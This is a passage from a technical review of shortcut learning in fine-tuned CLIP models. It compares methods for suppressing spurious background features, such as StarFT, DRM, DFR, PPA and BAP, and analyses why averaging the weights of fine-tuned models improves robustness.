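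The results on Trivedi and colleagues' two other datasets fit the distortion theory. When they fine-tuned CLIP's ResNet-50 on DomainNet sketches, for example, CKA fell to 0.609 and accuracy on other styles was 45.2%, compared with 80.1% for the probe. They still suspect shortcuts, because the model learned its training sketches well but reached only 76.1% on new sketches, 13 points below the probe.

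### A test for shortcuts in CLIP

The digits are an artificial shortcut, and Trivedi and colleagues did not train CLIP on them. Kim and colleagues looked for a more natural shortcut in CLIP. They fine-tuned ViT-B/16 on ImageNet with FLYP, which keeps CLIP's contrastive loss, and then had it classify the Waterbirds images using captions for "waterbird" and "landbird".

The model was fine-tuned on ImageNet rather than Waterbirds to measure the shortcuts it learns from ImageNet. Training on Waterbirds would have taught it the background shortcut directly. FLYP also keeps the text encoder in use, so the model can classify the birds without Waterbirds labels.

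Worst-group accuracy fell from 25.9% to 21.5%, while average accuracy barely changed, from 87.1% to 87.2%, because the weakest group counts for little in the average. Kim and colleagues report that accuracy fell both for waterbirds on land and for landbirds on water. A general bias towards answering "waterbird" or "landbird" cannot explain this, since it would have raised accuracy in one of these groups.

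Heat maps of the image regions that influence the model also support this explanation. When the model is fine-tuned with FLYP, these regions are mostly in the background of husky photographs, though zero-shot CLIP already associates huskies with snow.

Kim and colleagues ran the same test on two other datasets: PACS, which they group by image style, and CIFAR-10.02, which combines photographs from two sources. The table gives their results in per cent.

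| Model | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | PACS, worst group | CIFAR-10.02, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 25.9 | 87.1 | 87.4 | 47.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 27.1 | 85.6 | 87.6 | 62.5 |
| FLYP | 21.5 | 87.2 | 86.0 | 61.0 |

The results for full fine-tuning do not fit the spurious-feature explanation well. Full fine-tuning does worse than FLYP on the shifted ImageNet sets. If new background shortcuts were the cause, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds should have fallen further than FLYP's, but it rose by 1.2 points. This score is hard to interpret because the image features may no longer match the captions used in the test. On CIFAR-10.02, both methods raised worst-group accuracy by at least 14 points.

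FLYP's 4.4-point fall on Waterbirds is also small compared with the differences between evaluations of zero-shot CLIP. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports 70.1% for its weakest group, waterbirds on land, which is 44 points above Kim and colleagues' starting level. The effect is much larger when the fine-tuning data contain the shortcut. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on Waterbirds, ordinary training gave the same average accuracy as a method designed to discourage the use of backgrounds, but its worst-group accuracy was 23 to 32 points lower.

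### Reliance or damage

Even a large fall in worst-group accuracy would not prove that fine-tuning had taught the model a shortcut. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a model adds up evidence from the bird's shape and from the background, and answers correctly if the total is positive. The evidence from shape varies between photos with a standard deviation of 1. The background adds a fixed amount if it matches the bird and subtracts the same amount otherwise.

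| Model | Mean evidence from shape | Evidence from background | Accuracy, matching background | Accuracy, mismatched background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 2 | ±1 | 99.9% | 84.1% |
| Stronger reliance on background | 2 | ±2 | 100.0% | 50.0% |
| Damaged shape features | 1 | ±1 | 97.7% | 50.0% |

Worst-group accuracy falls to 50% in both cases. If a model already uses the background a little, damage to its shape features is enough to make the background determine its predictions. Fine-tuning could plausibly cause such general damage, since *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports that standard fine-tuning substantially changes the geometry of CLIP's features.

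The difference shows up in the groups with matching backgrounds, where damage should lower accuracy slightly. With FLYP, average accuracy held steady although both mismatched groups got worse, so accuracy must have risen in at least one matching group. This is evidence against uniform damage. But ImageNet training may have improved the recognition of birds in their usual surroundings and harmed it in other surroundings, which the domain-shift explanation would also predict.

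Retraining only the last layer, on data where the background no longer predicts the label, could help show whether fine-tuning damages CLIP's shape features or only changes how the model uses them. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) cites earlier work in which networks trained on spurious correlations had still learned the core features, and retraining the last layer was enough to recover them. If a fine-tuned CLIP model retrained this way matched the accuracy of zero-shot CLIP retrained the same way on images with mismatched backgrounds, the shape features would have survived fine-tuning. A lasting gap in accuracy would point to damage to those features.

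## Methods that suppress spurious features

To suppress a spurious feature, a method must distinguish it from a core feature. Class labels don't help, because snow and the dog's muzzle both predict "husky" in the training photographs. The method needs another source of information, such as a language model, a person, labels for the background or the model's own mistakes. The source largely determines which features the method can suppress and how much work it takes to apply.

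### Listing the cues in words

StarFT, short for "spurious textual alignment regularization", gets its list of spurious cues from a language model. Kim and colleagues prompted the model to list possible spurious correlations in classifying natural images, without giving it any information about the dataset. The list included background, texture and resolution. The researchers then prompted it for specific descriptions of each, such as "in the mountains" or "on the beach" for background. The main experiments use only the background descriptions, with the same list for every dataset.

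StarFT trains with FLYP's contrastive loss on ordinary captions and adds a penalty. To compute the penalty, it attaches a random background to every caption in the batch, so that "a photo of a husky" becomes "a photo of a husky in the mountains". Let x_i be the embedding of image i, s_j the embedding of the j-th altered caption, and c(i) the class of image i. For every caption j from a different class, the model's probability is

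$$q_{ij} = \frac{e^{x_i\cdot s_j/\tau}}{\sum_{j':\,c(j')\neq c(i)} e^{x_i\cdot s_{j'}/\tau}}$$

The sum leaves out captions of the image's own class, so StarFT compares a husky only with altered captions for beagles, fireboats and so on. Kim and colleagues mask the same-class pairs because zero-shot CLIP can be badly wrong about the true class on datasets like iWildCam, and copying its confidence there would hold back learning. If q̃_i holds the probabilities that the original CLIP gives for the same image and captions, the full loss is

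$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{KL}\big(\tilde q_i\,\Vert\,q_i\big)$$

The weight λ is 0.5 by default and declines linearly during training.

Suppose a batch contains a photo of a husky in the mountains and two altered captions, "a photo of a beagle in the mountains" and "a photo of a beagle on the beach". The captions differ only in the background, so how the model divides probability between them reflects how strongly it responds to scenery. Say zero-shot CLIP divides it 75 to 25. If fine-tuning moves this to 90 to 10, the penalty rises from zero to 0.09. If the division becomes even, which would mean the model had stopped responding to the scenery, the penalty is higher, at 0.13. StarFT therefore discourages the model from unlearning an old shortcut as well as from learning a new one. CAR-FT is similar in that it also holds the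 model's recognition of context at the zero-shot level.

The table gives results for ViT-B/16 after fine-tuning on ImageNet, in per cent.

| Method | ImageNet | Four shifted sets | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3 | 59.5 | 25.9 | 87.1 |
| FLYP | 82.6 | 60.6 | 21.5 | 87.2 |
| CaRot | 83.1 | 63.4 | 27.1 | 89.5 |
| StarFT | 82.9 | 64.4 | 40.2 | 90.1 |

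Under distribution shift, StarFT beats FLYP by 3.8 points and CaRot, the best preservation method in this comparison, by 1 point. With ViT-L/14, it reaches 76.1%, compared with 72.8% for FLYP. Its largest gain over FLYP is 6.3 points, on ImageNet-R. This doesn't fit the spurious-feature explanation very well, since renditions differ from photographs mainly in style and the penalty concerns only backgrounds. Some of the benefit probably comes from keeping the model close to CLIP in general.

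Waterbirds is a more direct test. Without training on that dataset, the model had worst-group accuracy 14.3 points higher than zero-shot CLIP's, while FLYP's was lower than zero-shot CLIP's. A penalty that holds the response to scenery constant cannot produce this gain by itself. Perhaps fine-tuning made the model better at recognising birds while the penalty kept the background from having more influence on its predictions.

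Part of StarFT's gain may have little to do with backgrounds if ViT-B/16 is biased towards predicting "landbird" whatever the background. The larger ViT-L/14@336px seems to have this bias. Yang and colleagues report that its zero-shot accuracy on Waterbirds is 99% for landbirds on land and 90% for landbirds on water, but only 56% for waterbirds on water and 34% for waterbirds on land. Correcting the bias alone would raise worst-group accuracy.

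StarFT also kept more of CLIP's general ability. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, its accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, was 69.0%, compared with 68.2% for zero-shot CLIP and 64.2% for FLYP. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned on iWildCam instead, StarFT scored 50.1 on the reference test, almost ten points above CaRot, so the penalty does little harm where CLIP is weak.

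### Describing the core features instead

Dual risk minimization (DRM) takes the opposite approach, in which the language model describes what defines each class and never has to name a spurious feature. Li and colleagues want a model with a low average loss whose loss in the worst domain also stays below some limit α:

$$\min_\theta R_s(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{d} R_d(\theta)\le\alpha$$

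R_s is the average loss on the training domain, and R_d is the average loss in domain d. Li and colleagues show that solving this problem is equivalent to minimising R_s plus a suitable multiple of the worst-case loss. A classifier that relies on backgrounds will do badly in some domain, so keeping the worst-case loss low requires relying on core features. Li and colleagues can't measure the worst-case loss from a single training domain, so they instead penalise the model for departing from the predictions of an ideal classifier that uses only core features.

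To approximate this ideal classifier, they asked GPT-4 for a short description of each class's appearance and told it to leave out the surroundings. For "cougar", it wrote "a large, tawny cat with a muscular build and a small head". CLIP seems to associate such descriptions with the object more closely than it does the class name. In one example, changing the background of a balance beam lowered the image's similarity to "An image of balance beam" by 28.6%, but its similarity to the description by only 1.7%. Changing the foreground instead raised similarity to the name by 7.6% and lowered similarity to the description by 57.0%.

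The similarities still need adjusting before they can serve as labels, because CLIP gives substantial similarity even to descriptions of objects that are not in the picture, and the amount varies by class. Let ξ(x, y) be the exponential of the similarity between image x and the description of class y, divided by the temperature. DRM rescales it using X_y, the set of training images labelled y:

$$\gamma(x,y)=\frac{\xi(x,y)-\min_{x'\in X_y}\xi(x',y)}{\max_{x'\in X_y}\xi(x',y)-\min_{x'\in X_y}\xi(x',y)}$$

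An image's true class then gets probability γ, and the other classes share the rest in proportion to their own values of γ. Suppose ξ ranges from 10 to 50 among the husky photographs, and one photograph has ξ = 40. Its soft label gives "husky" a probability of (40 − 10)/(50 − 10) = 0.75. If the only other classes are beagle, with γ = 0.3, and wolf, with γ = 0.6, they get 0.08 and 0.17. The formula gives "husky" a probability of one for the clearest husky photograph and zero for the least clear, so the method could not safely use these labels alone.

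The loss combines both kinds of label:

$$\mathcal{L}=R_s(\theta;\ \text{class names})+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[-\sum_y \tilde p_c(y\mid x)\,\log\hat p_\theta(y\mid x;\ \text{descriptions})\Big]$$

The first part is FLYP's loss with ordinary labels and captions. In the second part, p̃_c is the soft label, which Li and colleagues compute once, with the original CLIP, before training starts. The model keeps two sets of captions and so has two classifiers. At test time, DRM mixes their predictions:

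$$\hat p(y\mid x)=\beta\,\hat p_{\text{names}}(y\mid x)+(1-\beta)\,\hat p_{\text{descriptions}}(y\mid x),\qquad \beta=\frac{1}{1+\lambda}$$

With λ = 3, the descriptions have three quarters of the weight. If the class names give "husky" a probability of 0.9 and the descriptions give it 0.5, the mixture gives it 0.6.

The next table compares DRM with FLYP on ViT-B/16. The last two columns show results after averaging the fine-tuned weights with the zero-shot weights, as in WiSE-FT. The iWildCam scores are macro F1, and the rest are accuracies in per cent.

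| Dataset | FLYP, reference | DRM, reference | FLYP, shifted | DRM, shifted | FLYP averaged, shifted | DRM averaged, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.6 | 82.0 | 60.2 | 63.2 | 63.2 | 64.0 |
| iWildCam | 52.2 | 54.1 | 35.6 | 40.0 | 37.1 | 41.4 |
| FMoW | 68.6 | 68.7 | 41.3 | 45.9 | 42.0 | 46.1 |

On ImageNet, most of DRM's advantage disappears once both methods use averaging, which suggests that its gains there largely overlap with those from averaging. The advantage hardly shrinks on iWildCam and FMoW, where zero-shot CLIP is weak and there is less to preserve. Shortcuts are also likely on iWildCam, because each camera photographs the same scene repeatedly and species common at that spot appear against the same background.

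DRM requires about 20% more computation than FLYP. The choice of language model matters little. With descriptions from Llama-3 8B, a far smaller model than GPT-4, DRM still scored 39.2 on iWildCam under distribution shift.

### A detector proposes, a person decides

General lists like StarFT's miss cues that are peculiar to one class, such as the baby that usually accompanies a pacifier. Yang and colleagues search for these in the data. An object detector that accepts arbitrary words looks for a long list of everyday objects in the fine-tuning images. For each class and each object s, they then compute how much the model's accuracy depends on the presence of the object:

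$$\delta(s)=\mathrm{acc}(s\ \text{present})-\mathrm{acc}(s\ \text{absent})$$

For CLIP's ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the gap was 45 points between can openers with and without a can, 19 between erasers with and without a hand, and 15 between whistles with and without a ring. A large gap does not prove that a cue is spurious. Classifiers also do worse on taxis that are not yellow, but yellow is arguably part of what a taxi looks like. A person therefore has to decide which attributes on a short list are spurious, but doesn't have to label individual images.

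The training loss adds several terms to CLIP's own. Two of them draw together images of the same class and captions of the same class, and push different classes apart. Another does the same for groups, meaning combinations of class and spurious feature. For an image x_i and another image x_p from its group G, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{group}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{i,\,p\in G}\left[\log\frac{e^{x_i\cdot x_p/\tau}}{\sum_{p'\in G}e^{x_i\cdot x_{p'}/\tau}+\sum_{q\notin G}e^{x_i\cdot x_q/\tau}}\right]$$

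The loss pulls photographs of waterbirds on water together and pushes them away from photographs of waterbirds on land and of all landbirds. A version for captions does the same with text, so it doesn't require information about which photographs contain the spurious feature. Yang and colleagues freeze both encoders and train only the layers that project their outputs into the shared space.

The spurious-feature terms account for little of the method's large gain over ordinary training on Waterbirds. Training the same layers with CLIP's unmodified contrastive loss gave a worst-group accuracy of 77.1% with the ResNet-50 and 89.7% with ViT-L/14@336px, while the best versions of the new loss gave 77.5% and 90.5%. With the ResNet-50, average accuracy also dropped, from 93.5% with cross-entropy to between 83% and 85%.

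The terms had a larger effect on which image regions influenced the model. Yang and colleagues compared heat maps of these regions with boxes drawn around the birds. On the ResNet-50's worst group, the overlap score was 0.13 after plain contrastive training and 0.50 or 0.59 with the new loss. Zero-shot CLIP already scored 0.48, so plain training shifted the heat maps away from the birds even as it raised accuracy on that group. This suggests that either heat maps or worst-group accuracy must be a poor guide to what a classifier relies on.

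### Group labels and last-layer retraining

All the methods so far try to shape the features during fine-tuning. This may be unnecessary if the core features survive fine-tuning but the last layer gives them too little weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on each of several versions of Waterbirds, then evaluated it on ordinary Waterbirds images and on birds against plain grey. The figures are worst-group accuracies in per cent.

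| Training images | Tested with backgrounds | Tested on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird 50% of the time | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| Background always matches | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

Even the network that never saw a mismatched background recognised birds on grey almost as well as the one that had trained on grey. It had learned the core features, but the background overrode them. The network in the last row trained only on grey, so it couldn't have learned a background shortcut, yet it did only about as well on real backgrounds as the network trained on the 95% dataset. Unfamiliar clutter also seems to reduce accuracy, so a low worst-group score doesn't always mean the network learned a shortcut.

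The same held in a harder case, the pairs of images in which Shah and colleagues had found that networks ignore everything but the simplest feature. Kirichenko and colleagues found that networks trained with a perfect correlation had 0% worst-group accuracy. A new linear classifier on those networks' features still recovered the harder feature with high accuracy when it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but was much less successful when it was a small photograph and the correlation was perfect.

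After ordinary fine-tuning, deep feature reweighting (DFR) freezes the features and trains a new last layer on a small held-out set with equal numbers of images from every group. In that set, half of the waterbirds are on land, so the background no longer predicts the label and weighting it heavily would not help a linear classifier. This step worked much better with new images than with reused training images. DFR needs group labels, so somebody must have identified the spurious feature in advance and recorded it for each image in the held-out set.

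DFR can only reweight features that the network already has, and a single feature may mix bird and background. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied DFR to medical images and found that it can raise worst-group accuracy but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

### Using the model's own errors

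Group labels are expensive, but a classifier's errors can sometimes replace them. A classifier that relies on the background will misclassify images whose background is unusual for their class, so its mistakes identify the rare groups. An earlier method, JTT ("just train twice"), trains once and then gives the misclassified images extra weight in a second round. However, an ordinary classifier also gets many of the unusual images right. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by making the first classifier as biased as possible.

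Their method (PPA) keeps CLIP's encoders frozen and has three steps. First, let the rows of Z be the embeddings of the class captions. The matrix

$$\Pi = I - Z^{\top}(ZZ^{\top})^{-1}Z$$

removes from an image embedding everything that lies along those captions. A linear classifier trained on what is left can no longer use the directions that mean "waterbird" and "landbird" and has to make do with other information, mostly the background. On the Waterbirds training set, with a ResNet-50, its errors caught 80.4% of the images in the worst group, and 44.3% of the images it flagged belonged there. For JTT the figures were 78.6% and 24.1%.

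The second step splits each class into the images that the biased classifier got right and those it got wrong, which gives four pseudo-groups on Waterbirds. A new linear classifier h learns to predict the pseudo-group g of each image using the loss

$$\ell(g,h(x)) = -\log\frac{\exp\big(h(x)_g+\tau\ln\hat\beta_g\big)}{\sum_{g'}\exp\big(h(x)_{g'}+\tau\ln\hat\beta_{g'}\big)}$$

Here β̂_g is the pseudo-group's share of the training data, and τ is a constant near one, not CLIP's temperature. With τ = 1, training adds ln 0.01 ≈ −4.6 to the score of a group with a 1% share, so the classifier must learn higher scores for that group's members to compensate. At test time PPA removes this term but keeps the higher learned scores, so that rare groups aren't at a disadvantage. The third step sums the weights of each class's pseudo-groups, which leaves an ordinary classifier with one set of weights per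 class.

Zhu and colleagues compared PPA with DFR and other methods on CLIP, using Waterbirds and the hair-colour task from CelebA, where over 94% of the blond people in the training set are women. The table shows worst-group accuracies in per cent.

| Method | Group labels in training? | ResNet-50, Waterbirds | ResNet-50, CelebA | ViT-L/14, Waterbirds | ViT-L/14, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
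| Zero-shot | No | 54.2 | 55.0 | 26.5 | 27.0 |
| Linear probe | No | 7.9 | 11.9 | 65.9 | 28.3 |
| WiSE-FT | No | 49.8 | 85.6 | 65.9 | 80.0 |
| DFR | Yes | 73.2 | 80.0 | 89.7 | 85.6 |
| PPA | No | 84.3 | 91.1 | 87.2 | 90.4 |

PPA does better than DFR in three of the four columns without using group labels for training. With the true groups instead of inferred ones, it would reach 86.8% on Waterbirds with the ResNet-50, only 2.5 points more. However, Zhu and colleagues chose settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires group labels.

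The rows above it show that training only a linear probe on the ResNet-50's frozen features lowered worst-group accuracy by more than 40 points on both datasets. This is strong evidence that fine-tuning can teach a shortcut, at least when the training data are this lopsided. On CelebA, however, averaging the probe with the zero-shot classifier raised worst-group accuracy to 85.6%, which is above DFR and closes most of the gap to PPA. A preservation method can evidently undo a shortcut learned in fine-tuning if the original model relies on it less.

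### Changing the images

Altering the photographs is another way to break the link between an object and its setting. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (Xiao, Tang and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset in which every red admiral butterfly sits on a flower. If one removes the butterfly and leaves the flowers, a model that relies on the flowers will still predict "red admiral", while a robust model won't. Such an image is counterfactual because it shows what the camera would have recorded had one factor been different.

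Xiao and colleagues' method doesn't require anyone to label spurious features, such as the flowers in a photo of a butterfly. It computes an activation map, which scores each image patch by its contribution to the predicted label, and treats the high-scoring patches as the object. It then replaces these patches with the corresponding patches of another image from the batch. Leaving them blank works less well, because the map is imprecise and the remaining parts of the butterfly may be enough to identify it.

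An image without its butterfly has no obvious correct label, so the training loss uses the pretrained model's features as the target instead. If f is the image encoder in training, f̂ the original encoder, g the classifier and x_cf the altered image, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}\big(g(f(x)),\,y\big)+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{MSE}}\big(\hat f(x_{\text{cf}}),\,f(x_{\text{cf}})\big)$$

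The first term is cross-entropy on the original photograph, and the second is the mean squared difference between the two encoders' features on the altered version. The table gives accuracies for ViT-B/32, in per cent. In the rows with replaced patches, the replacements come from a single other image.

| Fine-tuning | ImageNet | Five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 63.4 | 48.7 |
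| Plain | 75.9 | 44.2 |
| WiSE-FT, even mix | 76.6 | 52.4 |
| Feature matching on unaltered images | 76.9 | 51.3 |
| Feature matching, random patches replaced | 77.6 | 52.7 |
| Feature matching, context replaced | 77.2 | 52.6 |
| Feature matching, object replaced | 77.5 | 53.1 |

The full method gains 8.9 points over plain fine-tuning under shift. Matching CLIP's features on unaltered photographs, a preservation method that involves no counterfactuals, contributes 7.1 of those points. Replacing random patches adds 1.4, and targeting the patches at the object adds another 0.4. The causal argument that motivates the method therefore explains only a small part of the gain.

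There is still slight evidence that masking works differently from averaging. On ViT-B/32, masking beat WiSE-FT by about two points on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, where objects appear in odd settings, but fell slightly behind on renditions and sketches. The pattern was the same on ViT-B/16, with margins of 1.3 points or less. Averaging with zero-shot CLIP also improved both reference and shifted accuracy for a plainly fine-tuned model, but not for the masked one.

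Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, decide in advance that the background is the spurious feature and train the image encoder to ignore it before fine-tuning. They start from the observation that CLIP represents a scene roughly as a sum, so the embedding of a dog on a beach is close to the embedding of the dog plus that of the beach. The cosine similarity between the scene and the sum is about 0.8, compared with around 0.7 for supervised networks.

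If embeddings add up like this, averaging can cancel the background. The method, background-invariant anchor pre-training (BAP), pastes one cut-out object C onto K random backgrounds b_k and averages the embeddings from the original encoder f*:

$$\bar z=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f^{*}(C\ \text{on}\ b_k),\qquad a=\frac{\bar z}{\lVert\bar z\rVert}$$

The backgrounds average out to nearly the same vector for every object, and the variance of the random remainder shrinks in proportion to 1/K. The object therefore distinguishes one anchor a from another. BAP then trains the encoder to map each object to its anchor on any background, by minimising one minus the cosine similarity between the object's embedding and the anchor. Afterwards the encoder stays frozen, and users train a linear probe for each task.

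Zaazou and Thomas tested BAP on ordinary Waterbirds and on a version whose training set has no mismatched backgrounds. The control in the table was trained on the same pasted images with ordinary class labels. The figures are worst-group accuracies for CLIP's ViT-B/16, in per cent. DFR has no score in the last column because it needs examples from every group.

| Method | 95% matching | 100% matching |
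|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 61.6 | 24.5 |
| LP-FT | 72.6 | 23.8 |
| WiSE-FT | 67.0 | 22.0 |
| DFR | 91.3 | – |
| Control with the same pasted images | 82.7 | 71.4 |
| BAP with linear probe | 92.1 | 91.8 |

BAP scores almost the same in both columns, but its training included many birds on mismatched backgrounds, because it pastes birds onto random scenes. Those birds and scenes came from the two collections used to build Waterbirds. The control had the same advantage and did 20 points worse with perfect correlation, so the anchors contribute something that the extra images alone do not.

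BAP learns from collages, so tests on natural photographs matter more. On pairs of similar birds photographed in usual and unusual surroundings, it raised worst-group accuracy by more than ten points over the original encoder. It gained 30 points at distinguishing cars from trucks, although none of the vehicles pasted into its training images were trucks. These gains depend on the anchors. When Zaazou and Thomas replaced them with one arbitrary vector per class, the encoder still learned to ignore backgrounds, reaching 90.2% on the artificial test, but it lost most of CLIP's original abilities and fell to 11.7% on natural images.

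BAP needs only a few cut-out objects. Using fifty came within three points of using the full set of about 5,000, provided that each object appeared on enough backgrounds. Its main limitation is that it can only suppress features that can be cut away from the object. It would not work on CelebA, where the task is to classify a person's hair and the spurious feature is the person's gender. The encoder also becomes worse at recognising places, which is a drawback for tasks such as classifying beaches.

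### The same idea in robot policies

Robots that learn from demonstrations face a similar problem. Their policies are often vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. If every demonstration of one task comes from a camera on the left, the policy may learn to perform that task whenever the view is from the left. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) set up this failure in simulation. After the camera views were swapped, an ordinary policy never completed the task it was told to do, and it scored 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1 for performing the other task instead.

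Their method, DILL, trains one encoder to give the same output for a video clip when its viewpoint, lighting or background changes, and another to capture those visual conditions. The policy then learns to predict the first encoder's output for the next moments of the task and to base its actions on that prediction. In the swapped test, success rose to 0.58 and the shortcut score fell to 0.05. On a physical robot, instruction following rose from 29.7% to 80.2%. As with BAP, the designers choose which visual changes count as irrelevant, and DILL does not suppress other shortcuts, such as demonstrators' habits. The researchers also point out that a background pattern can be misleading in one task and part of the task in another, so a policy that always ignores it will sometimes do worse.

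## A third account: many different spurious features can be better than few

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, argue that a model can also become more robust by using more spurious features, provided that they lead it to make different errors. Suppression methods, by contrast, try to remove every spurious feature. Lin, Tan and colleagues use their account to explain why WiSE-FT, which averages the weights of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models, often beats both under distribution shift.

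According to *On Defining Neural Averaging* (2025), it is still unclear why averaging works. *Barycentric Anchored Weight Search for Robust Model Merging* (2026) gives the common intuition that averaging moves a model to a flatter region of the loss, where a shift in the data does less harm. Lin and colleagues reject this explanation, citing earlier work in which flatness failed to explain many experimental results.

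### Images that both models get wrong

The average of zero-shot CLIP and the fine-tuned model correctly classified many images that both models got wrong, so its gains don't come only from giving the right answer when one of them does. Lin and colleagues found this by sorting the images in ImageNet and its five shifted variants by which of the three models classified them correctly. On only about 0.5% of images in each dataset, both original models were right and the average was wrong. Lin and colleagues subtracted this share as an estimate of how often averaging changes an answer by chance, and a substantial share of images that only the average got right remained. On ImageNet-R, the remaining share was larger than the whole gain from averaging, because the average did worse than the better original model on images that only one of the two got right.

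Their example of how two models' wrong predictions can combine into a correct one has three classes. In the training photos, dogs are black and stand on floors, cows have dotted fur and stand on grass, and camels are brown and stand on sand. One model has learned to use shape and background, and the other has learned to use shape and fur. The test image shows a brown dog on grass.

| Model | Dog | Cow | Camel |
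|---|---|---|---|
| Uses shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Uses shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Both models give "dog" a score of 0.4, so averaging leaves it unchanged. "Cow" and "camel" each get a high score from only one model, so averaging halves those scores.

The arithmetic works equally well when the errors have nothing to do with spurious features. Suppose fine-tuning has damaged CLIP's features for drawings, so that the fine-tuned model classifies a drawn husky as a wolf, while zero-shot CLIP classifies it as a malamute. Averaging could correct that error too. The images that averaging corrects therefore show that the two models make different mistakes, which is also compatible with the domain-shift explanation. Lin and colleagues also present heat maps in which the two models rely on different parts of an image and the average relies on more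 varied parts, but such maps can't establish which parts are spurious.

### Features as votes

To show that spurious features could produce this effect, Lin and colleagues analysed a simplified classifier. Every image has several core features, which they call invariant, and several spurious ones. Core features always indicate the true class. Spurious features do so in training, but under distribution shift each one keeps its link to the class only with probability 1 − p. Otherwise it indicates one of the three classes at random, so that

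$$P(\text{true class}) = 1-\frac{2p}{3}, \qquad P(\text{each wrong class}) = \frac{p}{3}$$

The analysis assumes unlimited training data, very little noise, and features that are equally strong, do not overlap and fail independently. Each model uses only some of the features. Under these assumptions, classification amounts to a vote in which each feature the model uses gives one point to the class it indicates.

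In the main example, each model uses two core and three spurious features, and the models have no features in common. The true class always gets two votes from the core features, so a single model can go wrong in only two ways:

| Votes of the three spurious features | True class | Leading wrong class | Probability | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All for the same wrong class | 2 | 3 | 2p³/27 | All |
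| Two for one wrong class, one for the other | 2 | 2 | 6p³/27 | Half |

Noise breaks the ties, so half of them count as errors. The total error is 2p³/27 + 3p³/27 = 5p³/27.

The averaged model has four core votes and six spurious ones. It is certain to be wrong if all six spurious votes go to one wrong class, or if five do and the sixth goes to the other wrong class. The combined probability is 14p⁶/729. There is a tie if five votes go to one wrong class and the sixth to the true class, or if the wrong classes get four and two. This has a probability of 4p⁵/81 + 2p⁶/243. Counting half the ties as errors gives

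$$A_{\text{single}} = 1-\frac{5p^3}{27}, \qquad A_{\text{average}} = 1-\frac{2p^5}{81}-\frac{17p^6}{729}$$

The second formula matches Lin and colleagues' Proposition 1. But for the single model, the proposition prints 1 − p³/9, which includes the errors from ties but omits the certain ones. The paper's appendix derives the correct error rate, 5p³/27. At p = 0.9, the correct formulas give accuracies of 86.5% for the single model and 97.3% with averaging, close to the 86.6% and 97.4% in the paper's simulations. The misprinted formula gives 91.9% for the single model, which makes the gain from averaging look half as large as it is.

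For a model with n_v core and n_s spurious features, the true class leads a given wrong class by n_v + (1 − p)n_s votes on average, and the random variation in this lead grows with √n_s. Accuracy under shift is then approximately an increasing function of

$$t=\frac{n_v+(1-p)\,n_s}{\sqrt{n_s}}$$

Averaging two equally good models that share no features doubles both n_v and n_s, which multiplies t by √2. The lead doubles while its variation grows by only about 41%, because the errors of different spurious features partly cancel.

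Adding spurious features is not good in itself. With two core features and p = 0.9, a model is always right if it uses one spurious feature, but right only 86.5% of the time if it uses three and 84.3% if it uses four. Removing all the spurious features would be best. Lin and colleagues favor diversity for a practical reason. Methods that try to learn only core features have seldom beaten ordinary training on real datasets, partly because they may need a great many training domains.

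Their analysis can also reproduce the gain from averaging seen in WiSE-FT. Suppose the zero-shot model uses two core and four spurious features, while the fine-tuned model uses one core and six different spurious ones. At p = 0.9, counting votes gives accuracies of 84.3% for the zero-shot model, 65.0% for the fine-tuned one and 87.7% for their average. The fine-tuned model relies more on spurious features, in line with the spurious-feature explanation, yet averaging it with the original model still improves on the original. The gain can disappear if the second model is much weaker, for instance if it uses no core features.

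These accuracies are averages over many possible shifts and do not bound accuracy under the worst one. In the main example at p = 0.9, the averaged model misclassifies almost every image of a given class in about 1% of test environments, compared with 5.4% for a single model. It is also optimistic to assume that failures are independent. A change from photographs to sketches alters colour, texture and background at once, so models that rely on different cues may still fail together.

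### Why averaging weights differs from averaging outputs

Counting votes in this way describes averaging two models' outputs, but WiSE-FT averages their weights. In Lin and colleagues' analysis, the two methods give the same predictions if the models share no features. Averaging outputs gives a shared feature twice the influence of an unshared one, while averaging weights gives it four times the influence, because the doubling occurs in both the layer that selects features and the classifier.

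The next table applies this rule to the main example, with two core and three spurious features per model. It gives accuracies in per cent at p = 0.9.

| Features the models share | Outputs averaged | Weights averaged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3 | 97.3 |
| Both core features | 97.3 | 100 |
| One core and one spurious feature | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| All three spurious features | 86.5 | 67.6 |

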